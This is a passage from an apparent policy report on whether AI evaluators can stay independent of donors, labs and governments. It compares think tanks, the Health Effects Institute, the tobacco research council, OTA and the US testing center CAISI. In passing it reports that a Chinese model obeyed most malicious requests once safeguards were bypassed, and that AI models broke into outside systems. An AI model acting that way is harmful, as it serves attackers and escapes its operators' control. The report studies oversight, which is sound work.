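This is modest evidence against capture by donors. A funder who fears an AI catastrophe had less reason to welcome this reassuring result than an alarming one, yet RAND put it at the top of its policy newsletter. The study was already under way when the House letter arrived, so the letter cannot explain why RAND did it, though it might have made RAND keener to publicize the result. The result applied only to the chatbots of 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

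### Paying for people in government

Donors to think tanks can influence policy through staff who join the government as well as through reports. Matheny founded his previous think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, in 2019. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan then played an important part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

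Buchanan joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. He told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all the ethics rules, had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and had worked his whole career to keep the United States ahead of China. The timing partly supports him. CSET was already studying China and advanced technology before Anthropic existed, so its first grants cannot have been meant to help that company.

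Another arrangement in the same White House is harder to defend. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarized Politico's reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid several employees of the science office. In Buchanan's case the government bore the cost, but here a donor heavily invested in AI companies covered the pay of officials working on AI policy.

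The Horizon Institute for Public Service does this kind of placement on a larger scale, putting fellows with AI expertise into federal agencies and Washington think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy has supported it, and Matheny was on its board in 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* advertises a newer program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who want to work on AI security in government soon.

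A donor can influence think tanks, as it can evaluators, by choosing whom to support, without instructing anyone. Fellowships add another risk, because the officials who read a think tank's report may have the same background as the people who wrote it. Kwak's account of cultural capture suggests that they will find the report more persuasive for that reason. But the government badly needs people who understand AI, and both Biden and Trump have borrowed AI experts from outside. Many of the people who share a worry about AI risk would also like to see the labs restrained, so sharing that worry is not the same as being loyal to a lab.

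### Company money at general think tanks

Many broader policy institutes take money directly from AI companies. The Brookings Institution, for example, has long disclosed in its technology commentary that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon give it general, unrestricted support. Readers cannot tell from these disclosures how much the companies gave or what Brookings decided not to study.

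Some think tanks disclose less. The Searchlight Institute, which has urged Democrats to regulate AI lightly, had not disclosed its board. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the board includes Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor with a stake in the chip company Nvidia. Light regulation and more data centers would probably benefit Nvidia, so Coxe has an interest in the institute's conclusions. That does not show that she influenced them, just as Moskovitz's Anthropic shares do not show that he influenced CSET's. Coxe's interest favors looser rules on AI, while critics accuse Moskovitz's grantees of wanting stricter ones.

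The best-known allegation that a technology company influenced a think tank concerns New America, which had received more than $21 million from Google and Eric Schmidt by 2017. In June of that year, Barry Lynn, who ran its program on monopolies, publicly praised a large European fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Schmidt had let the think tank's president know he was displeased, and that she told Lynn a few days later that his team had to leave. New America denied that Google played any part in the decision and said that Lynn had failed to be open with colleagues. Lynn took his team elsewhere and continued to criticize Google, but the researchers who stayed may have become more wary of criticizing donors.

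No study appears to have measured whether gifts from AI companies or AI safety donors change what think tanks publish, so the evidence is anecdotal. Any effect would be difficult to measure because think tanks choose their own questions and donors tend to choose think tanks they already agree with. Funding effects are easier to measure among rating agencies, which judge the same bonds, and in drug trials, which compare the same pills. Researchers could compare what one institute wrote on AI before and after a large gift, using similar institutes that got no gift as a control. They would also have to count the subjects the institute dropped.

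### Would an FFRDC for AI be more independent?

An FFRDC would solve several of these problems. It would not need fees from labs or grants from their investors, and it could pay more than the civil service does. Rival labs might also be more willing to share secrets with it than with a consultancy that works for their competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the ability to combine several companies' confidential information as one advantage of such centers.

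The government already has organizations that could take on some of the work. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs, maintains a public catalog of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS and has a laboratory for testing AI that agencies plan to use. Its cybersecurity FFRDC works for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Pentagon, according to Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*.

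Access to unreleased models would be a weak point. The rules let an FFRDC see government and supplier data. That works well for a fighter jet, because the government is buying the jet and can demand the drawings. But a lab may sell chatbot subscriptions to an agency without owing it early access to an unreleased model. Unless Congress required labs to cooperate, or agencies made cooperation a condition of their contracts, the center would have to negotiate for access much as METR does.

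An FFRDC would also depend on its sponsor for nearly everything else. In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security extended MITRE's contract to run the standard international list of software vulnerabilities only hours before it was due to lapse. A sponsor's interests can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration's new push to test AI models put less weight than the Biden administration had on ethics and existential dangers, and more on immediate national security risks. An FFRDC would have had to follow, and might have produced excellent reports on cyberattacks while its work on whether AI systems could escape human control ran out of money.

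Having several sponsors would make an evaluator less likely to withhold a finding. In the earlier illustration, a 12% chance of losing a grant worth 20 meant an expected loss of 2.4, enough to silence an evaluator that would lose 2 by withholding its finding. If two agencies each supplied half the money and the finding angered only one, the expected loss would be 1.2, and the evaluator would publish. The rules allow joint sponsorship, and an agency that wants to leave must offer the others a chance to take over. But one agency must be the primary sponsor, and if they all answer to the same White House, a finding that embarrasses the president could anger them all.

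An FFRDC therefore seems best suited to questions on which the government wants the truth, as the Air Force did about its bombers. The government probably also wants the truth about whether a foreign model could help someone attack the power grid. An FFRDC would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model the Pentagon already relies on is safe, at least if no other organization were allowed to examine the model.

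## Why did one industry-funded research institute keep its credibility while another lost it?

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, has drawn about half of its core budget from vehicle makers for most of its history, and regulators still use its findings. The Council for Tobacco Research took all of its money from cigarette companies, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used the council to deceive the public. The most obvious difference is that HEI had a second sponsor, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could restrict what the vehicle makers sold.

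### A bargain between car makers and the EPA

In the late 1970s the EPA and the car industry were fighting over emission limits, and neither trusted the other's science. In 1977 Congress told the agency to ban any new vehicle or part that it found to threaten public health, and made manufacturers responsible for proving that their products were safe. In the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, EPA official Terry Keating described how the law put a heavy burden on the companies but gave the agency little reason to believe the research they would produce. Charles Powers of the engine maker Cummins and Michael Walsh of the EPA persuaded leaders on both sides to fund a joint institute, with each side paying about $3 million a year.

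HEI opened in 1980. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs joined him on the board. Both sponsors must approve board members, but the board then runs HEI without the sponsors. HEI's president testified to Congress that no board member may be a current employee of a sponsor (Greenbaum 2012, *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*).

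HEI's research committee asks both sponsors what they need to know, invites proposals and recommends which researchers to fund. The board makes the final decision. HEI's contract with the researchers lets it audit their work and obtain all their data. When they finish, a separate review committee, which had no part in the study, examines the results with help from at least two biostatisticians. HEI publishes this committee's critique with the researchers' report, whether or not the study found harm.

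HEI takes no policy positions. It may tell the EPA how strongly a pollutant is associated with deaths, but it leaves the legal limit to the agency. Gieryn would probably have called this boundary-work. It helps HEI because a car company and a regulator can both accept a report that does not take sides between them.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar committee members from working for a sponsor, but allow them to have had research money from industry or the EPA. Greenbaum argued that excluding everyone with such funding would lose some of the best experts.

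### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's hardest test concerned two studies it had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers published results from the Six Cities study, which had followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. The death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest, after the researchers allowed for smoking and other risks. A larger study using American Cancer Society data reported a similar pattern in 1995. Both studies linked higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 microns across and come mostly from burning fuel.

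The EPA relied heavily on these results when it proposed the first national limits on fine particles. It estimated the cost at $6 billion to $8 billion, while industry representatives spoke of hundreds of billions. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012), power, steel and car companies were among those that spent heavily to discredit the science. Critics demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. James Ware, one of the researchers, later admitted that they also disliked the idea of a hostile group combing through their files. In February 1997, even the EPA urged Harvard to release the data.

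Accounts differ on who was responsible for the outside check. The Harvard article credits the researchers, while the trade publication Truckinginfo reported that the EPA had negotiated the compromise. The Health Effects Institute (2001) wrote that Harvard and the American Cancer Society made the request, after pressure from industry, members of Congress and other scientists. People on several sides had called for an outside check before anyone knew the result, which made the result harder to dismiss later.

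HEI promised to keep the records private, and Harvard handed over a warehouse full of them. HEI chose an independent team, led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski, which first checked whether the data were sound. For the Six Cities study, the team compared a sample of about 250 original questionnaires and 250 death certificates with the file Harvard had analyzed. It found two wrong dates of death, two wrong causes of death, and about 15 errors each in the records of workplace exposure to dust and to fumes. It also found a programming mistake that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time. Correcting it added 14 deaths but barely changed the results. The team then repeated the original calculations and again found a 26% difference between Steubenville and Portage.

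Next, the team tried to make the association disappear. It used different statistical models and added other possible causes of death, such as other pollutants and features of the cities. The association survived, but with complications:

- It was strongest among people who had not finished high school, and the original papers had not shown this.
- It shrank when the team allowed for the fact that neighboring cities tend to have similar death rates.
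- In the American Cancer Society data, sulfur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning coal, was linked to deaths too. Including it in the calculation weakened the link with particles.

HEI published all of this in 2000 and concluded that more than one part of the pollution mix might be responsible for the deaths. The results were bad news for the vehicle makers because they confirmed that the studies the companies had attacked were sound. They only partly supported the EPA, since a rule aimed at fine particles might miss some of the harm if sulfur dioxide was partly to blame.

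### Who changed their minds?

The reanalysis came too late to affect the decision that had prompted it, because President Clinton approved the new limits in 1997, when HEI had barely started. The reanalysis also did not settle the lawsuits. Bachmann (2007), in *2007 Critical Review*, recounts that an appeals court had already accepted the evidence on fine particles in 1999, but objected to how the EPA had chosen the exact limits. The Supreme Court sided with the agency on that legal question in 2001.

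HEI's work mattered more in the next round. Bachmann, a former EPA official, credits the reanalysis with disproving the charge that the limits rested on "junk science". In 1996, members of the EPA's scientific advisory panel had suggested daily limits for fine particles ranging from 20 to more than 65 micrograms per cubic meter. By 2006, nearly all members supported a limit between 30 and 35. But scientists had published thousands of other studies in the meantime, so HEI deserves only part of the credit.

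When HEI presented the results, the president of the Engine Manufacturers Association, whose industry helped fund HEI, told Truckinginfo that he did not know the study but that "certainly there is some connection" between particles and health. He then asked whether low levels might be harmless, which was a narrower objection than calling the science junk.

Other business groups conceded less. After George W. Bush took office, trade groups including the US Chamber of Commerce again demanded the raw data, according to California Healthline's *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths*. In 2006 the electric utilities' trade association accused the EPA of cherry-picking studies, as EPOnline's *Study Links Fine PM With Respiratory, Cardiovascular Diseases* (2006) reported. Physics Today reported in August 2013 that the House science committee had subpoenaed the data behind both studies. John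 Graham, a Harvard risk analyst who had criticized the EPA's process, approved of giving the data to HEI but still wanted the public to have them. HEI's support for the analysis could not satisfy people who objected to taking someone's word for it.

HEI has also published findings that industry liked. Its own study of 90 American cities had found that deaths rose by about 0.4% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic meter of air. In 2002 scientists discovered a problem in the statistical software, and the corrected figure was about half as large. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Air Pollution Deaths Overstated, Study Finds" (2002) predicted that the correction would be used to attack the EPA's limits. HEI announced the correction anyway, and later published revised versions of other studies affected by the same problem. Its reviewers had originally missed the error, but an institute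 that simply favored its government sponsor would have had good reason to play it down.

### Criticisms of HEI

The National Academy of Sciences reviewed HEI in 1993 and found its research to be high quality but often not very relevant or timely. Cash and colleagues described this trade-off, and HEI's elaborate reviews probably made it worse. The academy advised HEI to look for sponsors outside the car industry and to worry less about keeping the two halves of its funding equal. In response, HEI broadened its board, research and sponsorship, but the reanalysis still took three years.

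HEI is also less separate from the scientists it judges than its organization chart suggests. By June 2001, a year after the reanalysis came out, HEI's research committee included Frank Speizer, who had helped start the Six Cities study, and Jonathan Samet, who led the 90-city study that HEI had paid for. The board appoints a separate panel to oversee each reanalysis, so Speizer's membership does not mean he supervised a check on his own work. But air pollution research was a small field, and a suspicious manufacturer could reasonably have asked whether the committee would want to embarrass a colleague.

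Much of the praise for HEI comes from its president and from EPA officials, who are not neutral. Stronger evidence of its credibility is that it published findings each sponsor would have preferred not to see, and both sponsors continued to fund it.

### HEI's federal money since 2025

The EPA and industry no longer contribute equally to HEI's core funding. The Health Effects Institute (2025) reported that revenue from the EPA's grant for its main air pollution program fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. EPA contracts for a separate program on oil and gas more than doubled, to $5.1 million, so the agency's total payments rose slightly. The institute gave no reason for the shift in its accounts, and the Trump administration was in office for only the last five months of that year.

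HEI has fared better than many other recipients of EPA money. Grant Witness' *EPA Report for Week of May 4, 2026* (2026), from a project that tracks canceled federal grants, puts lost EPA funding since February 2025 at $28.46 billion. In September 2025, HEI won a new five-year EPA grant of $15 million, according to HigherGov's award record. That is $3 million a year, the same amount the agency paid when HEI began, although prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980. If industry keeps giving $5.3 million a year, the EPA will supply just over a third of HEI's core funding.

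The award record also lists the agency goals that the grant is meant to serve, which include clean air and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". Equal funding protected HEI because the EPA and the car companies wanted different things. If the agency comes to share the industry's goals, both sponsors could push HEI in the same direction.

### The promise of 1954

In December 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had just reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice caused tumors. On the advice of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They announced it on January 4, 1954, in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. The companies wrote that they regarded people's health as a responsibility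 "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to fund research into every aspect of smoking and health, under a scientist of national standing and an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

The tobacco companies kept part of this promise. The committee hired Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Respected scientists joined the advisory board and gave grants to researchers at leading universities. But company executives controlled the committee itself. Its first chairman was a retired president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and Hill & Knowlton supplied much of the early staff. In 1964 the companies renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research.

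The advisory board funded a good deal of sound science, much of it on the basic biology of cancer and heart disease, but little of it tested whether cigarettes caused either. In a 1989 survey, most of the scientists who held the council's grants said that smoking was addictive and caused deadly diseases, while the industry that paid them still called the evidence inconclusive. Alexander Spears, a research executive at the cigarette maker Lorillard, had written in a 1974 memo that the industry chose its joint research for purposes such as public relations, politics and lawsuits, rather than to meet specific scientific goals.

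From the mid-1960s the council also paid for "special projects", which the companies' lawyers chose without the advisory board's approval. The lawyers looked for studies that might suggest other causes of disease, and for scientists who might make good witnesses in court or before Congress. Outsiders could not easily tell these projects from research the board had approved.

The council sometimes tried to influence how researchers worded their results. In the early 1970s it paid Freddy Homburger, a researcher in Massachusetts, to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke, and some of the hamsters developed throat tumors. Homburger later said that the council's representatives pressed him not to call the tumors cancer and warned that he would get no more money if he did.

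The council closed under the tobacco settlements of 1998. In 2006, in a case the US government had brought against the tobacco companies, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for decades. She found that they had used the council to prolong a false controversy about whether cigarettes cause disease, and that lawyers had steered the special projects. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

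### Which differences mattered?

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) and the tobacco industry's research council both had eminent scientists, an advisory structure that looked independent, and money pooled from competing companies. Pooling did not protect the council's credibility, because the rival cigarette makers all wanted the same answer about cancer. HEI was also funded by the EPA, which wanted an answer it could defend in court and could have withdrawn if the car makers had interfered. The institute would then have been worth little to the car makers, who were paying for research that the EPA would believe.

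Control over the agenda probably did more damage at the council than any pressure on results. The council's grantees could publish honest work for decades without threatening its funders, as long as nobody paid them to study the question most dangerous to those funders. The statistical studies of sponsorship in medicine would largely miss this kind of influence, because they compare the results of research that was actually done. HEI's research committee asks its sponsors for ideas, but two sponsors with opposing interests make it harder to avoid a subject altogether.

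The council and HEI differed less in researchers' freedom to publish than it first appears. Scientists with ordinary council grants were generally free to publish, and Homburger ran into trouble over work the council had commissioned directly. HEI is unusual in publishing an independent critique with every report, so a researcher who softened a finding would have to get it past reviewers with access to the data.

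The car makers may have accepted all these constraints because they faced a regulator. After 1977 they had to show that their vehicles were safe, and the EPA could act against them if it did not believe their evidence, so they needed an institute the agency would trust. Cigarette companies gained far more from doubt. No federal agency could restrict cigarettes on broad health grounds until Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration that power in 2009, so for most of the council's existence, leaving the question unresolved did the companies little harm.

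This explanation is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it. HEI and the council differed in all four respects, so nobody can tell what would have happened to HEI without the EPA's money, or to the council with a regulator watching. Their sponsors' products also differed. A car company can fit a better filter and go on selling cars, but no cigarette maker had a safe cigarette to sell instead. The council was also founded in 1954, when the public expected less disclosure from researchers.

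The evidence about the two institutes is also unequal. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents, including the Spears memo. Nobody has searched HEI's files in the same way, and the council looked much more respectable before its files became public. A fair test would need many industry-funded institutes, some with a government sponsor and some without, chosen before anyone knew which had kept their reputations.

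AI evaluators have some of HEI's features. Donors provide most of METR's funding, and Anthropic cannot veto its risk analyses, so METR has more freedom than Homburger had. But none of the main evaluators has a board that both the labs and a regulator must approve, and a lab can still narrow an inquiry by declining requests for data. Evaluators also lack a standing outside committee that sees all the evidence and publishes a critique with each report. No American agency has the power over AI models that the EPA had over cars, so labs have less need of an evaluator that the government believes. The most useful part of HEI's example for AI evaluators may be its work as a second reader of confidential data. Nobody has yet done this for METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Six Cities case suggests that a trusted second reader can check such evidence without publishing it, though Congress was still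 demanding the data 13 years later.

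## Can a government capture or discard the organizations that advise it?

A government can do both, even when an organization takes no money from industry. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had spent most of two decades earning a reputation for fairness. In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, to stop publishing its reports.

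### An office that served both parties

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members were tired of relying on the president's experts for advice on projects such as missile defenses and a supersonic airliner. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the chambers. The board hired the director and approved the studies, which committee chairs usually requested. For each study, OTA gathered a panel of outside experts and interested groups. Its reports generally set out several options without recommending one.

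The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) became neutral to survive, more than because of its staff's professional ethics. In its early years, Republicans suspected Senator Edward Kennedy of running it for his own purposes. An adviser who works for one president can do well by supporting that president's plans, but OTA served hundreds of members of Congress with opposing aims. If it took sides, it would offend members who might control its budget after the next election.

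OTA could still be blunt. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts review it instead, and stood by it after they supported Carter.

In January 1995 Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress after promising to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of Congress's budget. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, led an effort to save it, and the House voted at one point to keep its work going. But the final budget funded only its shutdown, and OTA closed that September.

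Some Republicans thought that OTA leaned toward the Democrats, or that its reports came too late to help with legislation. Bimber put more weight on the new majority's need for a visible sacrifice. OTA was also easy to give up, because its reports went mainly to committees and few members needed them for their own work. Congress kept the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from every member's office.

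Members of each party on OTA's balanced board could object to a slanted report before it came out, which protected the office's credibility. The board did not protect OTA's funding, because neither party would lose much if the office closed. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, had two sponsors that both needed it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the executive order on AI that RAND staff had advised on. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. No law established it, so a later commerce secretary could change its name and purpose without asking Congress. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models, and late that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly published evaluations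 of a model from each company.

The US AI Safety Institute's agenda began to change soon after President Trump returned to office. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement sent to the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said the center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

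The technical work changed less than the name, because the old institute had also studied hacking and biological weapons. Its taskforce on national security risks, set up in November 2024, had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

The government's priorities were easier to see in the choice of models for public reports. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for Communist Party talking points. In September, CAISI reported that the most secure model it had tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a later CAISI evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026.

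Results like these can be accurate and still suit the government, much as honest research suited the tobacco companies. American officials had more reason to publicize the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of American ones.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites Washington Post sources who said the administration pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which it was fighting with at the time. His work there was a real potential conflict of interest, but the administration could have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models. Removing him altogether during that dispute looks more like a political decision than an ethical one.

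His successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On May 5 NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported (*CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). Within a week, the Commerce Department had taken the details of the new agreements off its website, according to Reuters (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head, Stanciuc reported (*Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*,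 2026). CAISI gave no reason.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The executive order called for a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by August 1. The administration finished the framework on time but would not release it to the public, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the framework.

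Strangely, all this happened as the White House was growing more worried about AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order and a national security memorandum four days later as signs of a more cautious approach. The administration seems to have wanted both more testing and more control over who heard about the results.

That control has since moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White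 House office, citing two anonymous former officials. By then the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, and it would benefit from both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than half of OTA's in 1995, without adjusting for inflation. In July the White House started a program to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities but did not name the center among the participating agencies, according to Сизов.

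There is strong evidence that politics has shaped who runs the center and what the public sees. Nobody has produced evidence that an official changed a test result, but this would be hard to detect without published reports. The White House may have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers. That would justify removing passages from a report, but not withholding every report. Unlike the evaluator in the earlier illustration, the center's staff cannot decide whether to publish, because their superiors make that decision.

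Officials could also use secret findings against a company they dislike. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the market, and Lutnick lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. If the department ever based such an order on an unpublished test by its own center, outsiders could not check whether the test supported it.

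### Britain's change of name

Britain had renamed its institute a few months before the United States did. In February 2025, days after both countries declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The timing suggests that Britain acted partly to please the new American administration, but no document shows this.

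The same day, Kyle's department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's model Claude could improve public services. The ministry therefore hoped to benefit from a company whose models its own institute tests. It also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. An institute inside such a ministry might hesitate to embarrass a lab even if the lab never complained, because a minister could. Kyle had said in 2024 that the government would legislate to make the institute an arm's-length body, but the institute is still part of the ministry.

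So far, British ministers have used their power more gently than American ones. AISI still studies how people could lose control of AI systems, and it still publishes. In October 2026 it reported on Mythos 5, a model whose maker the government had been courting. This is reasonable evidence that the ministry does not suppress everything a lab would dislike, but weaker evidence that it would allow findings that embarrass ministers, such as a serious flaw in an AI system they had bought for public services.

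### The White House Accord

The most important American agreement on outside evaluation gives no formal role to CAISSI, at least in the published accounts of it. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

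- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

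The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They conceded that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the Accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only a start. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

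Neither Mascellino nor Basu says that anyone outside the companies would choose or approve the auditors, so each company presumably picks its own, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. A lab could satisfy the third layer with METR, with a consultancy it pays, or with a firm that has never tested a frontier model. The auditor reports to the board committee, and a company that ignored the report would break no law. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

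The Accord may still help evaluators a little. A signatory that refused all outside assessment would be breaking a public promise to the president, who has shown that he can hurt a company without a new law. But this enforcement depends on the president's mood, and he could punish a minor lapse by a lab he dislikes while ignoring a serious one by a lab he likes. Evaluators would also still have no way to demand anything themselves.

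On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a four-member team led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that the team coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

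The government could learn from incident reports what a lab's chosen auditor missed or left out. That would depend on whether labs had to file the reports and whether anyone outside the White House could read them. Neither of the Force's first tasks includes choosing the labs' auditors or checking the auditors' work.

### Which evaluators are acceptable?

In September, shortly before the Accord, Curi described a race to decide which outside groups would get to evaluate AI companies. Some of METR's critics objected to its staff's ties to labs and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems.

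The objection is older than the current administration. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were upset that a researcher with links to effective altruism was expected to be appointed to the US AI Safety Institute. They worried that the movement's views could compromise the agency's objectivity.

Critics can point to money as well as beliefs. Several charities that fund AI safety work get money from Anthropic investors. Crozier (2026) accuses supposedly independent organizations of relying on backing from the company's allies in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Anthropic also supports Public First, a political group that favors AI safety rules. According to Hashim and Irwin, in October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC (a fund for independent election spending) backing Scott Wiener, a California politician known for AI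 safety bills. To a Republican official, the lab, its investors' charities and the evaluators may look like a single political camp. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller rivals. An evaluator could help such a strategy without faking anything, by studying the dangers that make the best case for regulation.

People who suspect that the critics want to avoid scrutiny also have evidence. The super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim described its aim as to "discourage AI regulation". Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Some of the executives who doubt the evaluators' independence run companies that the evaluators would test. The administration also stopped CAISI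 from publishing, although CAISI was a government agency and did not depend on effective altruist donors.

The alternatives in Curi's report have conflicts of their own. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, but as a large government contractor it would have reason to keep federal agencies happy. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models, which would make competitors the inspectors. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, who has fewer obvious conflicts but could hardly inspect several labs alone. A White House official thought the companies had the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they wanted, and said, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, replied in effect that voluntary transparency is good but lasts only as long as the companies' goodwill.

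The critics are right that the ties exist, but they have not identified a METR finding that those ties made false. They also apply their standard unevenly. If friendship with lab employees disqualifies an evaluator, employment at the lab should disqualify the lab's own staff even more. Still, some critics may not be trying to escape scrutiny. An official could sincerely distrust effective altruists and still want someone to test the models, and the June order suggests that some people in the administration do.

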